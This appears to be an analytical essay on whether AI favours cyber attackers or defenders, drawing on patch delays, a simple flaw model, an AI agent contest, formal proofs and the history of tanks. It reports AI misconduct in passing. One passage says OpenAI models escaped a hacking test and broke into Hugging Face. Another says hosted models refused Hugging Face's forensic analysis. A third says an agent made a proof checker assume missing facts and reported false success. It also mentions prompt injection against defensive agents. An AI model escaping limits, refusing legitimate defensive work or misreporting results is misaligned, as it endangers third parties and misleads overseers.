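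WannaCry's victims were fortunate that Marcus Hutchins, a security expert with no connection to them, found a way to limit its spread. The attackers received about $250,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage they caused.

### Why installation stays slow

Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that the speed of producing fixes was not what held back the security of most systems. They were concerned with the ordinary organisations they call trailing-edge, which often have not installed the patches already available, so faster patch-writing gives them still more to install. The backlog Anthropic described in 2026, with thousands of flaws waiting for someone to confirm or patch them, affects a different group, open-source maintainers who receive unusual numbers of reports.

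An organisation that receives a patch must first check whether it uses the affected version and whether the flawed feature is switched on. It then tests the patch with its other software, plans the installation and carries it out without interrupting its work for too long. A factory or hospital may have few chances to restart a system. The danger of an update breaking something is also more immediate than the danger of an attack, particularly if the organisation runs old custom software whose developers have left.

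Many owners cannot patch their equipment themselves. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But makers of industrial controls and network equipment had built the same library into their products. Their customers had to wait for each maker to add the fix, test the whole product again and send out an update. This took weeks, and it never happened where the maker had gone out of business. Such products can stay in use for many years after support ends because they still work.

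Small staffs slow all of this, and money often arrives only after an attack. Equifax had more resources than most, yet an internal audit years before its breach found eight weaknesses in how it handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's computers and software, but Equifax had not carried out these recommendations when attackers found the old application its staff had missed. One executive was responsible for security and another for running the systems, and their departments communicated poorly.

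Spending little on security can look reasonable to a company that has never been attacked, especially as it bears only part of the loss when its customers' data are stolen. Murphy and Stone argue that many such companies were safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI lets criminals attack more organisations cheaply, companies that have relied on being overlooked will need to improve quickly, while many others are trying to hire the same specialists.

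AI could help with some of this work. It can keep an organisation's list of machines up to date, which might have revealed the application that Equifax forgot, and it can identify flaws that don't matter because the affected feature is switched off. But every organisation has a different mixture of old and new systems, so a tool that works at one may need months of adjustment at another. Somebody also has to pay for the tool and act on its results. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software.

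### HAWK, a weakness with nothing to patch

Repair can be very quick when nobody has installed the faulty product. HAWK was a proposed method for making digital signatures, which prove who created a message or program, and was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

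PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so they did not have to write a patch or persuade anyone to install one. If the attack had been discovered ten years after HAWK became a standard, banks and the makers of browsers and devices might have been using it. They would have had to agree on a replacement and install it while attackers already knew the weakness.

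## Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same AI?

Giving attackers and defenders the same AI may shift the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers tend to gain first and defenders later. They apply the same reasoning to land invasions.

### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

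The offence-defence balance can change when both sides double their spending, so it is not a fixed ratio of costs. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful, so the defender gains if both sides double their spending. In 1940 France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, so France might have done notably better if France and Germany had both invested twice as much.

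In their model of an invasion, an attacker facing a small army can mass troops at a thinly held point and break through. If both armies grow somewhat, the breakthroughs get larger. But a front has a limited number of points, and only so many troops can usefully fight at each. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every point in strength, the attacker can no longer find a weak one.

Flaws in software are like points on a military front where an attacker could break through. When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost everything they find. As both sides find more, the overlap grows, until defenders already know about almost every flaw the attackers discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in War on the Rocks that the defender "will eventually discover every vulnerability that can be discovered".

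In some conflicts, though, adding weapons on both sides keeps helping the attacker as long as some defensive shots miss. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80 percent of interceptors hit, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Attackers can get through software defences in a similar way if defenders find flaws but do not repair them in time.

### An illustration with 100 flaws

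The numbers in this illustration are invented. A program has *N* flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. Defenders repair a share *r* of their finds in time to prevent an attack. Attackers find *N* × *p* flaws, and the chance that defenders have found and repaired any one of these is *r* × *p*. The number that attackers can still use is therefore

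*N* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

Better AI on both sides raises *p*. If defenders repair every flaw they find, *r* is 1, and the formula matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's for two sides that make equal efforts. The table gives the number of usable flaws when *N* is 100.

| Share repaired in time (*r*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 20.0 |
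| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 9.8 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 75.0 |

In the first row, attackers gain and then lose as AI improves. The number of usable flaws peaks when *p* = 1/(2*r*). If *r* is one half or less, *p* cannot pass that peak, so the number keeps rising and better AI alone never lets defence catch up. With perfect AI, defenders who repair in time 80 percent of the flaws they find still have more than twice as many usable flaws as they had at *p* = 0.1. They would have to repair about 91 percent in time to be no worse off.

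Many organisations are probably far below that, since those in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025. Murphy and Stone object that the argument assumes defenders invest in security and respond quickly, which lagging organisations often don't.

Repairing flaws promptly becomes much more valuable as AI improves. At *p* = 0.1, raising *r* from 25 to 100 percent removes less than one usable flaw, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. At *p* = 0.9, the same increase removes about 61. The result at *p* = 0.1 resembles security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders gained little by looking for flaws.

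### Shared discoveries and new code

Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model may find many of the same flaws. If they find exactly the same ones, the number that attackers can use falls to *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*). With 100 flaws, *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 80 percent, attackers have 10 usable flaws instead of 30. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that discoveries by highly optimised tools might overlap more than people's do now, which could offset the attackers' early gain. But unless defenders repair everything in time, the number of usable flaws also rises with *p*, so better AI still gives attackers more to use.

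The illustration also leaves out new code. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can add flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI coding assistants can also introduce flaws into widely used applications. Defenders win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

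An extended illustration shows how long that might take. Each month, both sides search the program afresh and developers add 50 flaws. Defenders who fail to repair a flaw one month can find it again and repair it later. Eventually monthly repairs equal new flaws, and the total number of flaws stops changing. Then AI improves, and *p* jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 on both sides.

| Share repaired in time | Usable flaws before the jump | Usable flaws just after it | Months until below the old level | Long-run level |
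|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51 | 95 | 1 | 11 |
| 50% | 95 | 495 | 5 | 55 |
| 25% | 195 | 1,395 | 14 | 155 |

Defence now catches up in every row, because defenders get more than one chance to repair each flaw. The slowest defenders still face more than a year in which attackers have more usable flaws than before, beginning at seven times as many. Often some owners never install patches, and their machines stay exposed indefinitely.

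Disclosures of real vulnerabilities have surged too. After a wave of serious disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the exponential rise in vulnerabilities would take a long time to level off. The extended illustration would lead us to expect this pattern, but counts of disclosed flaws do not show how many of them attackers can use.

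### A contest between AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) directly tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on a training platform. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their machine's services stopped working.

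| Result | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack when judged only on patches. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and so damaged the machine they were protecting.

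On the two stricter tests, the experiment found no significant difference between attack and defence, but it was too small to show that they were equal. For the strictest test, the margin of error runs from a defence lead of about 4 percentage points to an attack lead of about 30. The 46 results also came from pairs of teams working on the same machine, so they are less informative than 46 separate trials would be.

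Twelve matches ended in draws, most often because neither team captured anything. Fifteen minutes left little time for attacks that needed several steps, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. A team could also pass the strictest test if the attacking agent failed to find a flaw, even when the defending agent had not stopped it. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and in their paper they urge defenders to adopt it.

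The contest also left out the slowest part of real defence, which is testing patches with other software and waiting for suppliers. Each defending agent had only one machine and could patch it immediately. The results therefore mainly show how well an agent can find and fix a flaw on one machine, and they come from a model that is old by the standards of late 2026.

### Why an exploit is easier to test than a secure system

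AI may learn to attack more easily than to defend. Developers can train a model by having it attempt a task thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic test. In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, Montenegro (2026) argues that this favours attack because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

The test can be very simple. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for attacking agents, tests SQL injection by checking whether the agent can read a random piece of text from the database. On simulated company networks, a marker file in a folder reserved for the administrator shows that the agent has full control of a machine.

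Testing whether a system is secure takes more work than testing whether an attack succeeds, because the test would have to cover every route an attacker might take. A system that has never been broken into may just not have faced the right attack yet. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes the same imbalance in research on attacks against AI models, where an attack needs to work only once, under favourable conditions, but researchers expect a defence to hold against many kinds of attack.

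Attackers can also tolerate thousands of failed actions, whereas a defender's actions have to be accurate and reversible, according to Radware, a security company. A defender's mistakes can interrupt its own services, as happened to some agents in the contest. AI defenders can become targets as well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the defending agent will read.

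Defenders can use the attackers' test themselves, which answers part of this argument. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) recommends that defenders run attacking agents against their own systems. If an exploit stops working after a patch, that is good evidence that the patch closed that route. It doesn't show that every other route is closed, as Montenegro also recognises. But some useful facts about a system's defences are easy to check, such as whether a machine has a particular patch or whether a break-in on one part of a network could spread to another.

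Mathematical proof can protect against every attack route of a particular kind. In formal verification, a programmer writes a precise rule, and a computer checks a proof that the program obeys it for every possible input. For the invented file-sharing program, the rule could be that no request returns a file outside the shared folder. A proof checker gives a clear yes or no, so developers could use it to train defensive AI much as they use working exploits to train attacking AI. Montenegro himself attributes AI's strength in mathematics partly to easy checks of this sort.

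*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that defenders can gain a provable advantage only if they can automatically prove that patches add no new flaws and do not break older software. Such proofs could also expose incomplete patches like those Mierczuk and colleagues found. The Rust compiler already makes similar but more limited checks for memory errors.

A proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to write down. Proving that the file-sharing program obeys its rule would not stop a criminal who had stolen an employee's password. Well-equipped companies are also likely to benefit from proofs first, while trailing-edge organisations continue to depend on old software that has no proofs.

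Montenegro thinks the imbalance is permanent for the present kind of AI and expects better models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it. His argument explains well why AI learned to attack before it learned to defend. It is less convincing as a forecast, because proof checkers and memory-safe languages already provide tests that are easy to run for some kinds of defence. His firm advises technology companies, some of which sell security products.

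### How long does a head start last?

The comparison so far has assumed that both sides have equally good AI, but AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Montenegro, OpenAI divided its own programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for authorised users who look for flaws and test exploits.

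Suppose, in the extended illustration, that defenders get the better AI five months before attackers. If they repair half of their finds in time, there is no surge when attackers get it too. Attackers then have 77 usable flaws, fewer than the 95 they had at the beginning. If defenders repair only a quarter in time, attackers have about 500, which is far fewer than 1,395 but still more than twice the original 195. Slow defenders would need a longer head start to get the same protection.

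On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced). In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause will last until the classifiers improve.

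Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next frontier model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and does not affect the models people can already use (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The release pause bears more directly on a head start because it keeps finished models from the general public. Neither measure stops another company from releasing an equally capable model.

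Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can have the capability too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best restricted or hosted ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the gap has since stayed about the same.

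AISI's latest comparison used three new simulated company networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate for another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

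Cost and refusals are unlikely to hold back attackers who use such a model. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. However, results from a simulated network may not hold on a real one. AISI's estimate of the gap also applies to what models can do in tests, and attackers may take longer to put a new model to use.

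A head start of four to seven months gives defenders time to find and patch many individual flaws, at least in organisations that patch within weeks, so it can help them clear part of a backlog. It gives them little time to rewrite old software or replace equipment that no longer gets updates. Software makers typically took about eight years to adopt a defence against a whole class of attack.

Restrictions can also keep useful AI away from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attacker's roughly 17,600 actions. Radware reports that the hosted models Hugging Face tried first, Claude Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one.

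Hugging Face moved the investigation to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Programmes such as Daybreak may prevent some of these refusals by approving defenders in advance, but they are less help to a company that discovers a break-in before it has approval.

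## Where does the comparison between armour and software fail?

Software makers took about as long as peacetime armies to adopt an answer to a new threat, but this may be a coincidence, because the delays had different causes. Armies had to manufacture their answers. Software makers could copy theirs for almost nothing, but often needed millions of other people to use them.

### Copying, and what a patch removes

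An army that needs 2,000 anti-tank guns from factories making 100 a month must wait 20 months for them all, even if the design needs no changes. A company that has written a patch for two million computers can offer it to all of them the same afternoon. Fast copying therefore shortens the lag between adoption and general use, and most of the remaining lag is the time owners take to install the patch.

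Exploits are also easy to copy, which removes a delay that used to protect defenders. Britain sent a few dozen tanks to the Somme in 1916 and took another 14 months to get about 300 to the starting line at Cambrai. The German army used that time to learn how to fight them. The Slammer worm infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. Guns also wear down an attacker, who has to replace every destroyed tank, but an exploit that fails on a patched computer still works on unpatched ones.

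Cheap drones have made land warfare a little more like software. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects armies to produce cheap, precise weapons at an accelerating rate. But someone still has to build each drone, and many can attack only once.

A correct patch also removes the flaw it targets, so an exploit for that flaw no longer works on the patched computer, however skilled the attacker. Thicker plate, by contrast, may stop a particular shell, but the gun still works against older tanks, and its crew can aim at the tracks or the thinner sides. Patching therefore shortens the lag for a single flaw and gives it a definite end, but it does little for the class of flaws as a whole.

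### One tool for both sides

An AI agent that finds a software flaw can also draft the patch, whereas a tank and an anti-tank gun are separate machines, and an army can have many of one and few of the other. Firing a gun at a sample of armour shows whether the plate is thick enough but doesn't produce a thicker one. Because an agent can do both jobs, defenders can start on an answer before anyone has attacked, so the lag between the first attack and the first answer can be negative.

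The curl project has benefited in this way. Claude Mythos Preview's report described about twenty ordinary bugs besides the one low-severity vulnerability that Daniel Stenberg confirmed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg says the report contained barely any false positives and that the project was fixing the reported bugs it agreed were real.

The same model also helped researchers break a defence. Apple had spent five years building Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection against memory corruption that relies on features of its newest chips. Witts (2026), in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple's Flagship Security Feature*, reports that a small team using Mythos got past it in under a week. Breaking one version of a defence usually takes much less work than building it, and the protection may still stop most attackers. But the case suggests that AI can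 shorten how long a mitigation stays effective, as well as how long defenders take to produce one.

### What more protection costs

Designers can't keep adding armour to a tank without losing mobility. A steel plate one centimetre thick weighs about 79 kilograms per square metre, so an extra centimetre over 50 square metres adds almost four tonnes. The tank then needs a stronger engine and may be too heavy for some bridges.

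The closest equivalent in software is running speed. If each defence makes a program 5 percent slower, two make it about 10 percent slower and four make it about 22 percent slower, because the delays multiply:

1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.22.

That is more than twice the slowdown that Szekeres and colleagues found software makers would usually accept. Such slowdowns delayed adoption, much as weight did for tanks.

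Weight limits armour, and the slowdown a defence causes limits its use in software, but the software limit has been easier to relax. A steel plate of a given size weighs as much as it did in 1916, although composite armour gives more protection for its weight. Processors have become far faster, and chip makers can build some checks into the hardware. A known software defence can therefore go unused for decades and then spread once its overhead falls, as memory safety did on Android. The number of years since a defence was invented is a poor guide to when it will spread.

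### Orders and owners

An army can order its units to hand in their old guns and can train the crews who receive new ones. Millions of separate owners defend software, and nobody can order them all to install a patch. This lengthens the lag before a patch is in general use, sometimes indefinitely. Automatic updates give a few companies similar authority, as Microsoft had when it distributed Service Pack 2, but not over factories, hospitals and other organisations that choose when to install updates.

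In software, strong defenders also do less to protect weak ones. The minefields and guns at Kursk protected the troops and towns behind them. Patching a computer mostly protects that computer, although it also gives a worm one fewer place to spread from. An attacker who fails to break into a well-run bank can try a badly run clinic the same day.

### What a mathematical proof can exclude

A program can be proved free of a certain kind of flaw for every possible input. Armour has no equivalent, because no test can show that a plate will stop every shell that anyone might ever fire. The best-known program proved in this way is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory.

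The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote a precise description of what it should do, and a computer checked their proof that the C code behaves that way. For some processors the proof extends to the machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler that translates the C code. The proof rules out buffer overflows, because one would make the kernel depart from its description. According to seL4's website, it also rules out memory leaks and several other common programming errors. Not every version of the kernel has all the proofs.

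seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what they omit. On ARM processors, the developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct. The proof also starts only after the kernel has loaded, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. People have checked these parts by hand.

The proof holds only if the hardware works as the developers expect. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so the software that controls them needs its own proof. The kernel's proof does not cover secrets that leak through timing, which can happen if an operation takes slightly longer when a password begins with the right letter. It also does not cover mistakes in programs that run on top of the kernel, such as a banking program.

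Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI is changing this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's partner, Theorem, supplied a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

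The libraries already had small test programs that feed them random data to see whether they crash. For each test program, Claude had to prove that no input smaller than 64 megabytes would crash it. Claude found hundreds of real bugs, and when it found one, it patched the library and did the proof on the new version. The processor design in the model, RISC-V, is much less common than the x86 design in most PCs. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covered an entire Linux program on x86.

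Lim and colleagues object that a test program may use a library in only one way and so miss a flaw. In their example, a library hands over 64 bytes of data in pieces. A program asks for 40 bytes and then for 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the library wrongly compares the second request with the original 64, so it reads 16 bytes beyond the end. If the test program reads only once, Claude can correctly prove that the test program never crashes even though the library has this flaw. Lim and colleagues have written tests for 29 libraries, and these tests are meant to cover every permitted way of using each library. It is harder to prove that these tests never crash, because the proof has to cover sequences of requests of any length.

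An experiment with lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified, shows both the strength and the limits of proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory flaws in the program's own code, but it found one in the runtime, the software that every program written in the Lean language depends on. A 156-byte file could trigger that flaw. The agent also found that a false size in a file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

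The description of what a program should do can also be wrong or incomplete. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software. In a program for secure connections between computers, an agent mixed two pieces of data in the wrong order when it made the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the right order. The mistake was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an established program for the same job. Another time, an agent could not complete a proof, so it told the proof checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp caught this and banned the practice.

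Some flaws are especially hard to describe in advance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. An online shop that pays the same refund twice has such a bug even if its software never crashes or misuses memory, so a proof that the software never crashes would not rule the bug out.

A proof ends the alternation of attack and defence for the flaws it excludes. Attackers cannot defeat it with a better exploit, so they have to look for a weakness outside its assumptions. AI can greatly shorten the lag before a verified program exists. Philipp estimates that it reduced the effort of supervising the work by a factor of 20 to 40, but this rests on one comparison, in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. The lag before most people use verified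 software will probably shrink much less, because they first have to replace what they have.

### Old equipment and combined arms

Old armour and old software both stay in service, but software can last longer because it doesn't physically wear out. The victors of 1918 kept their slow tanks for years. Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, reported that an Anthropic researcher used Claude in April 2026 to find a flaw that had been in the core of Linux for 23 years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that COBOL, a programming language from 1959, is still common and may lack the tools to prove anything about programs written in it. It also warns that people may not adopt verified replacements even when they exist.

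Layered defence in software resembles the use of tanks, infantry and artillery together. In Philipp's project, official test data and trials with other programs exposed mistakes that the proofs had missed, and he credits the combination for the software's reliability. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two defences depend on the same faulty chip, that one fault can defeat both, just as machine-gun fire can separate a tank from its infantry and leave it exposed to men with grenades.

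### Slayton and Biddle on skill and organisation

Known defences spread slowly, which is also the best reason to think that organisation matters more than invention. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that attackers seem to have the advantage in cyberspace mainly because their goals are simpler and defenders manage their systems badly. She accepts that a complicated system gives attackers more flaws to find. But defenders have full access to their own systems, can check software before releasing it and can keep it up to date. Attack and defence require much the same skills, so she thinks states can prepare for both by concentrating on defence.

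Slayton compares what each side gains from success, minus what it spends, rather than costs alone. Like Glaser and Kaufmann, she ties the answer to specific opponents, but she also ties it to a specific operation, so it makes no sense to say that all of cyberspace favours attack.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. The largest expense was finding out how the machines worked, since much of that knowledge was not on any computer. The attack may still have been worthwhile, because both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent. Kello, in an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the high cost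 of such attacks keeps out weak attackers but doesn't give defenders the advantage, because the balance also depends on what defence costs.

Slayton found that skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides, but AI agents can now do much of that labour cheaply. This helps attackers with simple goals, such as stealing files, and helps defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems. It does less for an attacker who needs to know how a particular factory works, or for a company that doesn't know which computers it owns. As technical skill gets cheaper, the outcome is therefore likely to depend more on the organisational ability that Slayton emphasised.

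Stephen Biddle makes a parallel argument about land warfare in *Military Power* (2004). He thinks that results depend heavily on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which armies use their equipment, and that the same new technology can have opposite effects on armies that fight differently. Dupuy thought that assimilating a weapon mattered more than inventing it. Biddle goes further and believes that force employment has become more important since 1900, as weapons have become deadlier.

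Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in a Military Times article, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany's tank losses in 1943, counting replacements, came to 113 percent of the number it had at the start of the year, and Britain lost 98 percent in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people called the tank obsolete. Artillery in Ukraine caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle saw this increase as steady, and as one that armies had kept in check mainly by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

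Loss rates are weaker evidence than they look, because an army that keeps its tanks well back will lose few of them even if they have become useless for attack. Biddle was also writing in August 2023, before drones guided by optical fibre appeared in large numbers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. An article in War on the Rocks says drones are a real innovation but not necessarily a revolution. It quotes the historian Jeremy Black, who wrote that the age of cavalry "was really the age of bad infantry". If Black is right, Wintringham's mounted periods owed as much to the collapse of Roman institutions as to any change in weapons or armour.

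Slayton and Biddle both explain why similar technology can produce very different results, but neither shows that skill is always enough. A well-run company can still lose data through a flaw that only the attacker knows about, just as a well-trained German crew could not get a 37 mm shell through the front of a KV tank.

### Which inferences carry over

The existence of a working defence is weak evidence that most people at risk will soon have it. This was true of tanks, and it is at least as true of software that owners must update themselves. In both cases, practice is also likely to change before equipment does. Israeli crews brought infantry and artillery forward within days in 1973, and the owner of a vulnerable program can often switch off the affected feature or restrict access while waiting for a patch.

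Anti-tank weapons usually caught up faster than armour, largely because a new warhead could fit an old missile. The rule that weapons adapt faster than protection does not carry over to software, because a patch is a form of protection that fits into the existing program and can spread quickly. Rewriting the program is more like building a new tank. In both fields, the speed of adaptation depends largely on how much old equipment or code people must replace.

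The 20 years that armies typically took to assimilate a new weapon do not predict how fast a patch will spread. Wartime urgency shortened adoption, but software defenders cannot count on it because no single command feels the danger or controls the response. Fuller expected every improvement to meet a counter eventually. That fits mitigations well, since attackers have repeatedly bypassed them, but it does not fit flaws that a correct patch removes or a sound proof covers.
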